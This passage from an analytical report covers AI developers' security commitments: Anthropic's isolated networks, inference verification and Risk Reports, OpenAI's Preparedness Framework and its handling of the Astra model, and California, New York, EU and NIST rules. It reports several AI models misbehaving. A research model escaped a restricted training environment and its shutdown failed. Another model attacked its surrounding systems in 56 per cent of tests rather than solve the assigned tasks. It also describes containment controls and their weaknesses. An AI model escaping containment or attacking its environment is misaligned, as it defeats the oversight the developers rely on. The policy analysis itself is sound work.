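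In an update to the Roadmap on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It said it had built prototype environments and run work in them to measure the effect on productivity. It had examined the systems that would take longest to change before it could operate behind an air gap. It had listed the necessary controls and begun to introduce them in its real systems.

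However, Anthropic did little on physical security, "in favor of other work", even though the original goal had explicitly included it. Calling the goal broadly achieved is therefore generous. The networks were probably the more informative half of the experiment, though, because nobody knew how AI researchers would cope with an isolated network, while a company can look up how to build a secure room.

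The update gives no figures for lost productivity, which would have been its most useful result. Supporters and opponents of strong isolation disagree mainly about how much it reduces productivity, and Anthropic is one of very few organisations that have measured any of that loss. Even a rough range would help other companies and governments plan. The update also does not revisit the doubts from May, which the experiment was supposed to help settle.

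Anthropic plans to "deploy inference systems in isolated environments in the near future". This suggests that it has become more confident about isolation, at least for running finished models. Inference is the easiest place to start because it doesn't require researchers to experiment with the weights. "Isolated" need not mean air-gapped, though. If the systems serve customers, they need a connection to send answers out, and the strength of the isolation will depend on how narrow and well controlled that connection is.

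The plan also has no date for isolated networks. Anthropic declared the moonshot goal complete and removed it from the Roadmap, and none of the replacement goals includes such a deadline.

### Checking that the right model answered

The other moonshot project deals with an attacker who changes a model instead of stealing it. If someone altered the weights after training, the model might write subtly flawed code or serve the attacker's aims while appearing to work normally. Anthropic wants to be able to show that each answer came from a particular set of weights. It first called this provable inference but has used the name inference verification since October.

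The simplest part is to sign model outputs as they pass between Anthropic's internal systems, which reveals whether anyone has changed them on the way. Anthropic now signs all this traffic and has caught one rare and harmless error. But a signature alone doesn't show that the right model wrote the text, because a machine running altered weights could sign its output too.

To test that, a company could re-run a random sample of requests on a separate machine with a trusted copy of the weights and compare the answers. The comparison needs some tolerance, because chips round numbers slightly differently and even unaltered answers won't always match exactly. Re-running even 1 per cent of requests would make large-scale tampering hard to hide. If an attacker altered *k* answers and the check caught any altered answer it sampled, the chance that all of them went unnoticed would be 0.99 to the power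 of *k*. That is about 5 per cent for 300 altered answers, but 99 per cent for a single one.

Anthropic reported in October that it had a working prototype, running on its production systems, that checks which weights produced an output. It did not describe the method in the update. It dropped "provable" from the name because there are several ways to get high assurance, and the word suggested only the most demanding one.

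That one is a cryptographic proof, and Anthropic published a prototype of it on 2 November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system called FlashProve. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. For every answer, it can then produce a proof of this statement:

"I know weights *W* that match the published commitment, and running the model with *W* on this question gives this answer."

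Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. A customer could use it to confirm that an intermediary hadn't switched to a cheaper model. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help inspectors verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

The drawback is the extra computation. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, so an answer that normally takes one second of computing would take more than a minute. This rules out proofs for everyday traffic, but they could still be worthwhile for a few outputs where tampering would be very dangerous, such as changes to the code that controls access to the weights.

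Attestation can show that a chip is genuine and runs the expected firmware without showing that the model on it is unchanged. Inference verification fills this gap. It protects the model's integrity but not its secrecy, because it would not detect someone copying the weights without changing them.

### July 2027

The largest security goal still on the Roadmap is "Leveling up across the board", with a target date of 1 July 2027. Anthropic has a list of important improvements in many areas and aims to complete "a strong majority" of them. It compares security to a chain that fails at its weakest link, and expects to reach the goal by doing many small things well. This is a sensible way to stop criminals, who usually look for the easiest way in.

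In October Anthropic added data-centre physical security and platform security to this goal. Both matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more bare-metal servers, which run without a cloud provider's software layer. This gives Anthropic more control over its machines, but also makes it responsible for protections that providers used to supply. The Cathedral break-in, which exposed business systems that month, showed that much security work is also needed outside the data centre.

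A target set in October 2026 for July 2027 leaves less than nine months for the physical work. That is enough time to improve guards, locks, cameras and procedures, but probably not to change the walls or shielding of a building already under construction. The most useful physical goals would therefore also shape the design of later sites.

The date looks late given Anthropic's forecast. In the same Roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its models could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It would then have a model for which it recommends SL4 several months before it expects to finish a more general round of improvements.

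Anthropic says it expects to have accomplished "most" of the Roadmap's goals by the time models reach that point. Its list includes the moonshot projects, automated investigations of misuse and an "eyes on everything" system that records and analyses all critical AI development, but not the July hardening goal.

Early 2027 is the earliest date Anthropic considers plausible, not its central estimate, and many of the improvements will presumably be in place before the deadline. The monitoring system is due on 1 January and would help catch insiders as well as misbehaving models. Anthropic has not said that meeting every target would achieve SL4.

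### What Anthropic discloses in its Risk Reports

The new policy replaces fixed security levels with Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangerous abilities of Anthropic's models, the protections in place and the remaining risk, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic also makes a modest commitment to maintain the protections it describes in a report or disclose any change, usually in the next report.

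The first report, in February 2026, covers models under two levels of protection. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, was under ASL-3, and Claude Sonnet 4 was under the less extensive ASL-2. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research and could not yet help well-resourced groups make new weapons. It rated the risk from new weapons as low, but "with substantial uncertainty". So by Anthropic's assessment, no model in the report had reached a threshold for which the company recommended SL4.

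That report did not claim that Anthropic's controls would stop a determined state, and by August Anthropic had admitted that it could not defend against sophisticated insiders or the most sophisticated state attacks. The main advantage of the new system is that Anthropic is open about these limits. Under the old system, it only had to state whether it met a standard that did not cover those attackers.

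In August, Anthropic also treated weight security as a defence against its own models. It grouped weight security with sandboxes and code review, as measures that block harmful actions rather than detect them afterwards. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that one of its models had a severe and pervasive hidden misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if one did.

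The reports can't replace an independent check of the controls. The public version of the August report omits the caveats a reader needs to judge whether the controls work. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction, and it shares the full text with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have ordinary clearance, as it did before. This restriction makes a leak less likely, but it also means fewer people could notice a misleading claim.

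Outside reviewers could check what the public report leaves out. Under version 3.4, they receive an almost unredacted report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their own findings, including any objections to the redactions. Anthropic is required to use them only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate research, or if the Trust asks. It would be better to have them review the security sections every time, because the public is least able to judge those.

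### After the incidents of 2026

In response to the incidents of 2026, Anthropic made commitments about containing its models. The main ones are stricter rules for testing partners, announced on 31 August, and the suspension of live internet access for its internal evaluations, announced on 9 October.

Both measures directly address the failures. The October decision is more convincing because Anthropic gives up the ability to see how its models behave on the live web before customers do. But a suspension can end, and Anthropic will have to decide what controls would make it safe to reconnect.

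None of this is in the RSP, which Anthropic has not revised since July. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy, in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic must record the change in its public change log. Anthropic could relax its testing rules without these steps, unless it has described the rules in a Risk Report. Moving the most important rules into the policy would make them harder to drop once the incidents are no longer in the news.

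Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These are independent experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They could check claims that readers of a redacted report have to take on trust. They would also increase the number of people with sensitive access, so Anthropic has to vet and monitor them in a way that doesn't let it remove evaluators it finds inconvenient. The company plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support such access and protect the evaluators' independence.

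At the end of November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause is closer to the spirit of the 2023 policy than anything in version 3.4, and suggests that Anthropic will accept a commercial cost without a rule that forces it to. But a state would still want to steal the weights of unreleased models, which are protected by the same defences that Anthropic said in August could not stop a state.

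## What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, commits it to stop developing any model that reaches the higher of the framework's two capability thresholds until it has worked out suitable protections. Anthropic gave up a similar promise in February 2026. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra might have reached that threshold. It released Astra to the public 27 days later, after pausing some of the work and tightening security for the rest.

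### From four risk levels to two thresholds

OpenAI published a trial version of the Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated each model's risk on a scale from low to critical, once before safeguards and once after. OpenAI could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

OpenAI's security requirements depended on a model's rating before safeguards. A model rated high or critical needed security suited to that level, to stop its weights from getting out ("prevent model exfiltration"). This was sensible because a thief can remove the safeguards, leaving the more dangerous version.

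OpenAI called for trusted AI chips, among other measures, in its 2024 post "Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI". *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* outlines how OpenAI protected weights in its own research systems at the time. OpenAI published it partly so that other labs could learn from it. In an update for the February 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) listed strict access controls, break-in tests by insiders and outsiders, and rewards for reporting flaws. It said these measures protected its training environments and its most valuable algorithmic secrets.

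The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings because they had played no part in its decisions. A model is now rated High if it significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

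| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
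| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI must apply a standard set of security controls to any model that reaches the High threshold in any of the three areas. If the area is biology or cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. Cybersecurity is the only area where it also needs safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. Models that reach the Critical threshold need safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release them.

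The speed test for self-improvement would give a late warning, because a generation of progress would have to take about four weeks and that pace would have to last for several months. After three months, OpenAI would have produced about three new generations. OpenAI acknowledges that the test is a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman researcher. Anthropic's equivalent threshold requires only that progress double in speed, provided that automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

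### Security controls for High models

The framework lists these practices for High models:

- OpenAI works out who might attack and how, and updates this analysis regularly.
- Protection has several layers, including physical security, divided networks, isolated workloads and encryption.
- Staff get only the access their jobs require. They log in with more than one proof of identity, from devices that OpenAI manages.
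- Changes to critical infrastructure need more than one approver, and OpenAI vets its suppliers.
- Staff are on call around the clock to respond to incidents, and OpenAI tests its own defences.
- Outside auditors check the controls, and OpenAI publishes a summary of the results.

OpenAI says its practices align with established security frameworks, including the NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on. This is only mildly reassuring, because the catalogue contains controls for everything from routine office systems to classified ones, and alignment with it doesn't show which controls a company has chosen.

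An auditor could easily check some items on the list, such as whether staff log in with two proofs of identity and whether someone is on call at all hours. Other items are harder to check because their wording is vague. Access to models must be "strictly limited", but the framework sets no maximum number of people. It requires "consistent patching" of known flaws but sets no deadline, whereas RAND expects critical updates within seven days at SL3 and above. Access to a High model "may require additional approvals". The framework does not cap outgoing data or require an air gap.

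The bigger gap is that OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how strong an attacker the controls should stop. OpenAI says they protect against "external and internal adversaries", which covers everyone from amateur hackers to intelligence services. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has embarrassing exclusions, but outsiders can at least read what it doesn't cover. A company that followed OpenAI's whole list would probably reach either SL2 or SL3, depending on how thoroughly it did so.

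The list also stays the same whatever the model can do. A model that helps novices make a known poison gets the same security as one that does the work of a research engineer, though a rival company or state would want the second far more.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate concern about where OpenAI set the thresholds, especially in cybersecurity, because no other area triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. It also notes that the framework includes very little about the tests themselves, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models.

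OpenAI justifies leaving details open by saying that the field is moving fast. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the policy "a living document", and the framework says that many of the techniques in its appendix need further research. This is a fair reason not to prescribe exact safeguards against misaligned models, but it doesn't explain the missing deadline for patches, since security teams set such deadlines routinely.

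### Who can say no

A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but it can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The framework says the group can't "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair.

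The board can reverse decisions and is the only body in the framework that can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but it will get most of its information about a model from the people whose decisions it is checking.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The framework gives the formal duties to the advisory group, so a reorganisation would not in itself break any rule. But the group needs specialists to run the tests and write the reports it reviews.

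The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These are good conditions, especially the public announcement. OpenAI did not invoke this clause when it explained its decisions about Astra in August and early September.

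### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

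Its security section is shorter but in places more definite. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, logs access to them, and requires more than one person to approve access. The approval rule improves on the 2025 wording, under which extra approvals were only a possibility. "Unreleased" presumably means weights that OpenAI hasn't published for anyone to download, which would include those of the models behind ChatGPT. Access controls and inspections protect the buildings.

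The document also says that OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default". A sandbox with restricted egress can still connect to outside networks, as the Hugging Face break-in showed less than two months later.

OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors and looks for unusual activity to guard against insider threats. Computer logs would help catch someone copying files, but not someone hiding an audio recorder in a conference room, which prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of doing.

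The top tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons repeat the Critical definitions almost word for word, but the promise to halt development appears only in the voluntary framework. OpenAI won't deploy the model without further measures if the remaining risk is too high, and it may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable. This implies that development depends on acceptable risk, but it is much weaker than a commitment to halt.

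Neither framework sets separate security rules for data centres abroad, including those OpenAI builds with foreign governments through OpenAI for Countries. The general controls presumably apply there too, but locks and inspections don't protect against a host government that uses its own laws to demand access. It would be better for OpenAI to publish minimum terms before negotiating stricter ones with each country. These would state which models may run abroad, who may enter the server halls and who holds the encryption keys. Governments would then know what they have to accept, and OpenAI would be under less pressure to make concessions in any one deal.

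### The rule for Critical models

The Preparedness Framework uses almost the same wording for Critical models in all three areas. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard.

The word "specified" weakens a commitment that otherwise sounds strict, because OpenAI could specify a control long before installing it. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the specification, and it doesn't define "development". If "development" covers all work on a model, a halt would also stop the tests and safety research needed to lift it.

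Other passages in the framework partly address this gap. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of a Critical model during development, so it can't resume work with only a written plan. The framework also calls for extra safeguards if OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical. Read as a whole, it requires OpenAI to stop, write the standard and put the protections in place before continuing.

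OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### Seven weeks in the summer of 2026

OpenAI first stopped work because of the Hugging Face incident in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused research-cluster runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could restart.

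OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Models often run code during this stage of training, so a weak sandbox is particularly dangerous.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that tests over the previous few days had shown a large advance in Astra's hacking ability. The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of weights, sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet these controls. It also promised to recommend controls to the outside organisations that test its models.

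Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing a model's release because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

By 18 August the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which makes sense because a pause that also stops safety work may achieve very little.

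OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. In one test, Astra had found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. OpenAI had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments. Astra went on general release on 3 September.

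### How isolated is isolated?

OpenAI applied its strictest rules to work involving Astra or other cybersecurity models, and to all other cyber-related workloads. It said meeting the higher standards had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. The measures vary widely in how much they isolate a model.

| Measure | What it does | Is it full isolation? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes | Confine code that a model has written, and software that its output might compromise | No, they limit what the code can reach |
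| Network isolation for riskier work | Adds barriers, so that one compromised program isn't enough to reach the internet | No |
| Fewer shared services and standing privileges | Leave an intruder or a model fewer ways to move between systems | No |
| Encrypted checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) | Make a stolen copy useless without the key | No |
| Offline training, from October | Removes live internet access from training | Close to it |

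OpenAI's description of its "network isolation" suggests something weaker than an air gap. It designed the controls so that no single compromise would let anyone reach the internet or other internal networks. That goal makes sense only if several compromises together could open a path.

The weaker version may still have been the right choice for August. OpenAI could add barriers within weeks, while a physically separate network would have taken much longer. Reducing standing privileges also helps against human thieves.

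### Did OpenAI halt?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI paused only the Astra development work that fell short of the new controls, and kept each paused workload on hold until it complied. Axios reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt".

By OpenAI's own practice, the rule should have applied from 7 August, when the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI said in its May document that it had previously treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. The framework also already calls for extra safeguards when OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical. OpenAI could argue that the rule applied only from 1 September, when it confirmed the level, and that the new controls existed by then.

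OpenAI could also argue that its list of 7 August was the specification, which would mean the halt ended the day it began. The list names kinds of control, such as "sandboxed execution", but doesn't specify how strong each must be. Eleven days later, OpenAI was still describing requirements it had "defined and started implementing".

The two-week pause is poor evidence that the threshold rule works, because OpenAI dates the pause from the Hugging Face incident. Without that incident, Astra's test results might have led to a much smaller interruption. Still, OpenAI held back its largest run and accepted delays to a flagship product, which a company would not do if it didn't take the framework seriously. OpenAI served the rule's purpose reasonably well, although it followed the wording poorly.

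A better rule would say which activities must stop, which safety work may continue, and what evidence OpenAI needs before it restarts. Deciding workload by workload is sensible, but OpenAI adopted this approach under pressure, and it was interpreting the rule itself while wanting to resume.

### What Astra's release rested on

OpenAI said it had to prevent severe harm both from people misusing Astra and from Astra taking unauthorised actions itself. To prevent misuse, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added filters and initially restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of hacking requests, leaving about one in twelve for the other safeguards to stop. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent.

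OpenAI relied on alignment training and monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions. It built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

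Astra had to pass an alignment test before anyone at OpenAI could use it as a coding agent, and its use was then restricted for a period. OpenAI also encrypted Astra's checkpoints, tightened access to them, and introduced stricter isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists these measures first in its summary of the launch.

OpenAI's analysis does not treat theft as a separate route to harm. A thief would count as a malicious user, but the safeguards against misuse offer little protection once the weights are stolen, so encryption and access controls have to prevent the theft itself. OpenAI did not say which attackers these measures should stop, and the *Financial Times* later put the company at or just below SL3. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems would be very useful to an intelligence service, so protection against theft is the weakest part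 of the case for release.

### The second pause

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment. It used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models and that its means of shutting down the escaped model had failed.

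This was less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Either the environment already had the August controls and they weren't strong enough, or it lacked them and OpenAI had let a research model train under weaker rules than the summer's events warranted.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had barred internet access for frontier training. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI describes building an offline environment for its models, isolating it with several layers of defence, and using its strongest models to test that isolation.

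The ban on internet access goes further than anything OpenAI did in August. It is also a better rule than "more controls", because an inspector can test whether frontier training has internet access. The ban may still fall short of an air gap. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI publishes three-stage safety measures for AI in development* (2026, in Japanese), a summary of a post from 18 November, reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Even a true air gap needs tests for accidental connections, but the automatic stop suggests that OpenAI still considers such a connection possible.

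OpenAI can also now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. At the pace of the July break-in, which involved tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, a model could take at most about 20 actions in that time. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and in June OpenAI's staff saw a warning and decided to let the test continue.

### A standard still to be written

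On 18 August OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment. It had expected to make this update before any model became Critical, so the revision was already later than planned.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, went further in principle, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework "to codify these practices".

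No revised Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December, so the April 2025 text still applies. That text leaves the security standard for Critical models unwritten. OpenAI has improvised one for hacking, built around sandboxes, monitoring and training without the internet. These measures would be a poor fit for a model that reached Critical in self-improvement. Such a model would be worth stealing for use in a rival's laboratory, and protecting it would depend much more on secure buildings, secure chips and staff vetting, which OpenAI could not put in place during a two-week pause.

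## Standards, laws and the role of governments

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own security rules and can change them, but governments now set some limits. California and New York require the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, though the companies still decide how secure the model weights should be. The European Union's code of practice lists specific security measures. American agencies are drafting standards for AI data centres, but no private company has to follow them.

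### What is binding

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that don't sign the Code have to show by other means that they comply with the Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
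|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Providers of such models on the EU market |
| Attackers named | "Internal or external parties" | Same as California | Insiders, outsiders who are not states, and anyone else the company should expect |
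| What the company publishes | Its framework, which it must update at least yearly | Its framework, which it must review at least yearly | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where necessary |
| Who enforces the law | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |

The American threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. New York counts the operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as those in the original training run. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version of New York's law follows California's on which models it covers.

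The EU's threshold is ten times lower. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only five to 15 companies would have to comply. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

### Companies still choose their own level

Under SB 53's central duty, set out in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external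 parties".

That phrase covers everyone from a careless contractor to a foreign intelligence service, but it doesn't commit a company to stopping any of them. A framework designed to keep out amateurs could apparently comply as easily as one designed to keep out a state. This was deliberate. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill described a "light-touch approach" that set no particular standards.

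The duty to comply still matters, because a company breaks the law if it ignores a security measure published in its own framework. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The state's Attorney General imposes the penalty, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets that state's Attorney General seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for companies that spent tens of millions of dollars training a single model several years ago, and bad publicity would probably worry them more.

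Penalties for breaking their own rules also give companies a reason to write weak ones. For example, OpenAI's promise to halt development is missing from the framework it wrote for California and the EU. OpenAI may have had other reasons for leaving it out, but a cautious lawyer would have advised doing so. New York at least makes it visible when a company weakens its framework, because the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

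Both laws could become stricter without new legislation. A framework must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Once NIST finishes a standard for AI data centres, a company would have to explain publicly how it handles that standard. If the company wrote the standard into its framework, it would have to comply with it.

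New York lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

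State governments receive more information than the public does. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* explains that large developers normally send catastrophic-risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services every three months. New York requires summaries on a similar schedule, covering risks from models that a company uses internally. Companies send these summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and they have to fund that office. The office can add reporting requirements, but New York's Act doesn't provide for inspections of data centres.

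### A theft that nobody has to report

Under New York's law, a company has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". That clause would not apply if a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly.

New York's reporting rule probably wouldn't have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face either, since nobody was hurt. The Act covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

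The EU Code handles breach reporting better than New York's law because it doesn't require that anyone be injured. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and the Code explicitly includes theft of the weights and a model copying out its own. Five days is longer than New York's 72 hours, but governments most need to hear about these breaches because the same attackers may be inside other companies. New York's legislators could remove the injury requirement by deleting seven words from the law.

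### The EU's list of measures

Each company that signs the Code must define a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its measures should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, but states are covered only as "other expected threat actors". In setting the goal, the company must consider what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. A company close to automating AI research would struggle to argue that it didn't expect interest from states.

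The European Commission's list of measures includes the following:

- The company keeps a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and gets an alert if someone copies them to a device it doesn't manage.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keeps the keys in a dedicated security chip.
- It limits how fast data can leave through software that has access to the weights, and reviews who and what has that access at least every six months.
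- It does background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change the weights.
- It runs models in sandboxes so that they can't copy themselves out, and checks training data for tampering.

The background checks cover the very people Anthropic excluded from its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, the staff with access to the weights.

Taken together, the measures look closest to RAND's SL3. The list doesn't require an air gap, and the words "as appropriate" soften its rules on confidential computing, outside security reviews and break-in tests. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change, and can phase measures in as its models improve. Companies don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption is logical, but it means the duty to protect a model lapses once open models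 overtake it.

Signatories must explain their Security Goal and measures to the EU's AI Office, including how far these match guidance such as RAND's 2024 report. They can't redact what they submit unless a national security law requires it. EU officials will therefore probably see details of American companies' security that the American public can't.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, when the Commission could begin to demand information and access to models or order recalls. To use these powers well, the Commission needs people who can judge a security design. The Code's drafters urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to learn from Britain's AISI, which attracts experts by paying unusually high salaries for government.

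### NIST starts from supercomputers

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST published a first draft, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looks for threats that are new.

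They divide both kinds of facility into four zones. One does the calculations, one stores data, an access zone lets users and data in, and one lets administrators manage the rest. The access zone has far more connections to defend in an AI data centre, because it may have to answer requests from the public, fetch outside documents while answering, and share data with other systems.

Some of the other problems they identify are in the hardware. Most servers contain a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart and update the machine remotely. It works independently of the main operating system, so an intruder who controls it can bypass much of the server's security software. On shared chips, one customer's data can remain in memory when the next customer's job starts. Training across several sites requires connecting internal networks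 over long distances, which the SL5 draft forbids for weight enclaves.

Scale makes intruders harder to notice. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in these facilities fails daily and sometimes hourly. Some faulty chips also produce wrong answers without warning. A security team therefore has to distinguish deliberate tampering from constant accidental faults.

The draft's recommendations are sensible but general. Operators should log requests and the model's answers, check every user and device continuously instead of trusting anything already on the network, and use confidential computing. A person should approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. The draft mentions that some high-security data centres can limit the speed of data going in and out, but doesn't suggest a figure.

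Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft doesn't grade its advice by the strength of the attacker, so an auditor couldn't use it to decide whether a company is safe from criminals or from states. It doesn't cover the walls, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain or the staff, which NIST plans to address in related work. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September and does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

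### Why ordinary standards don't fit

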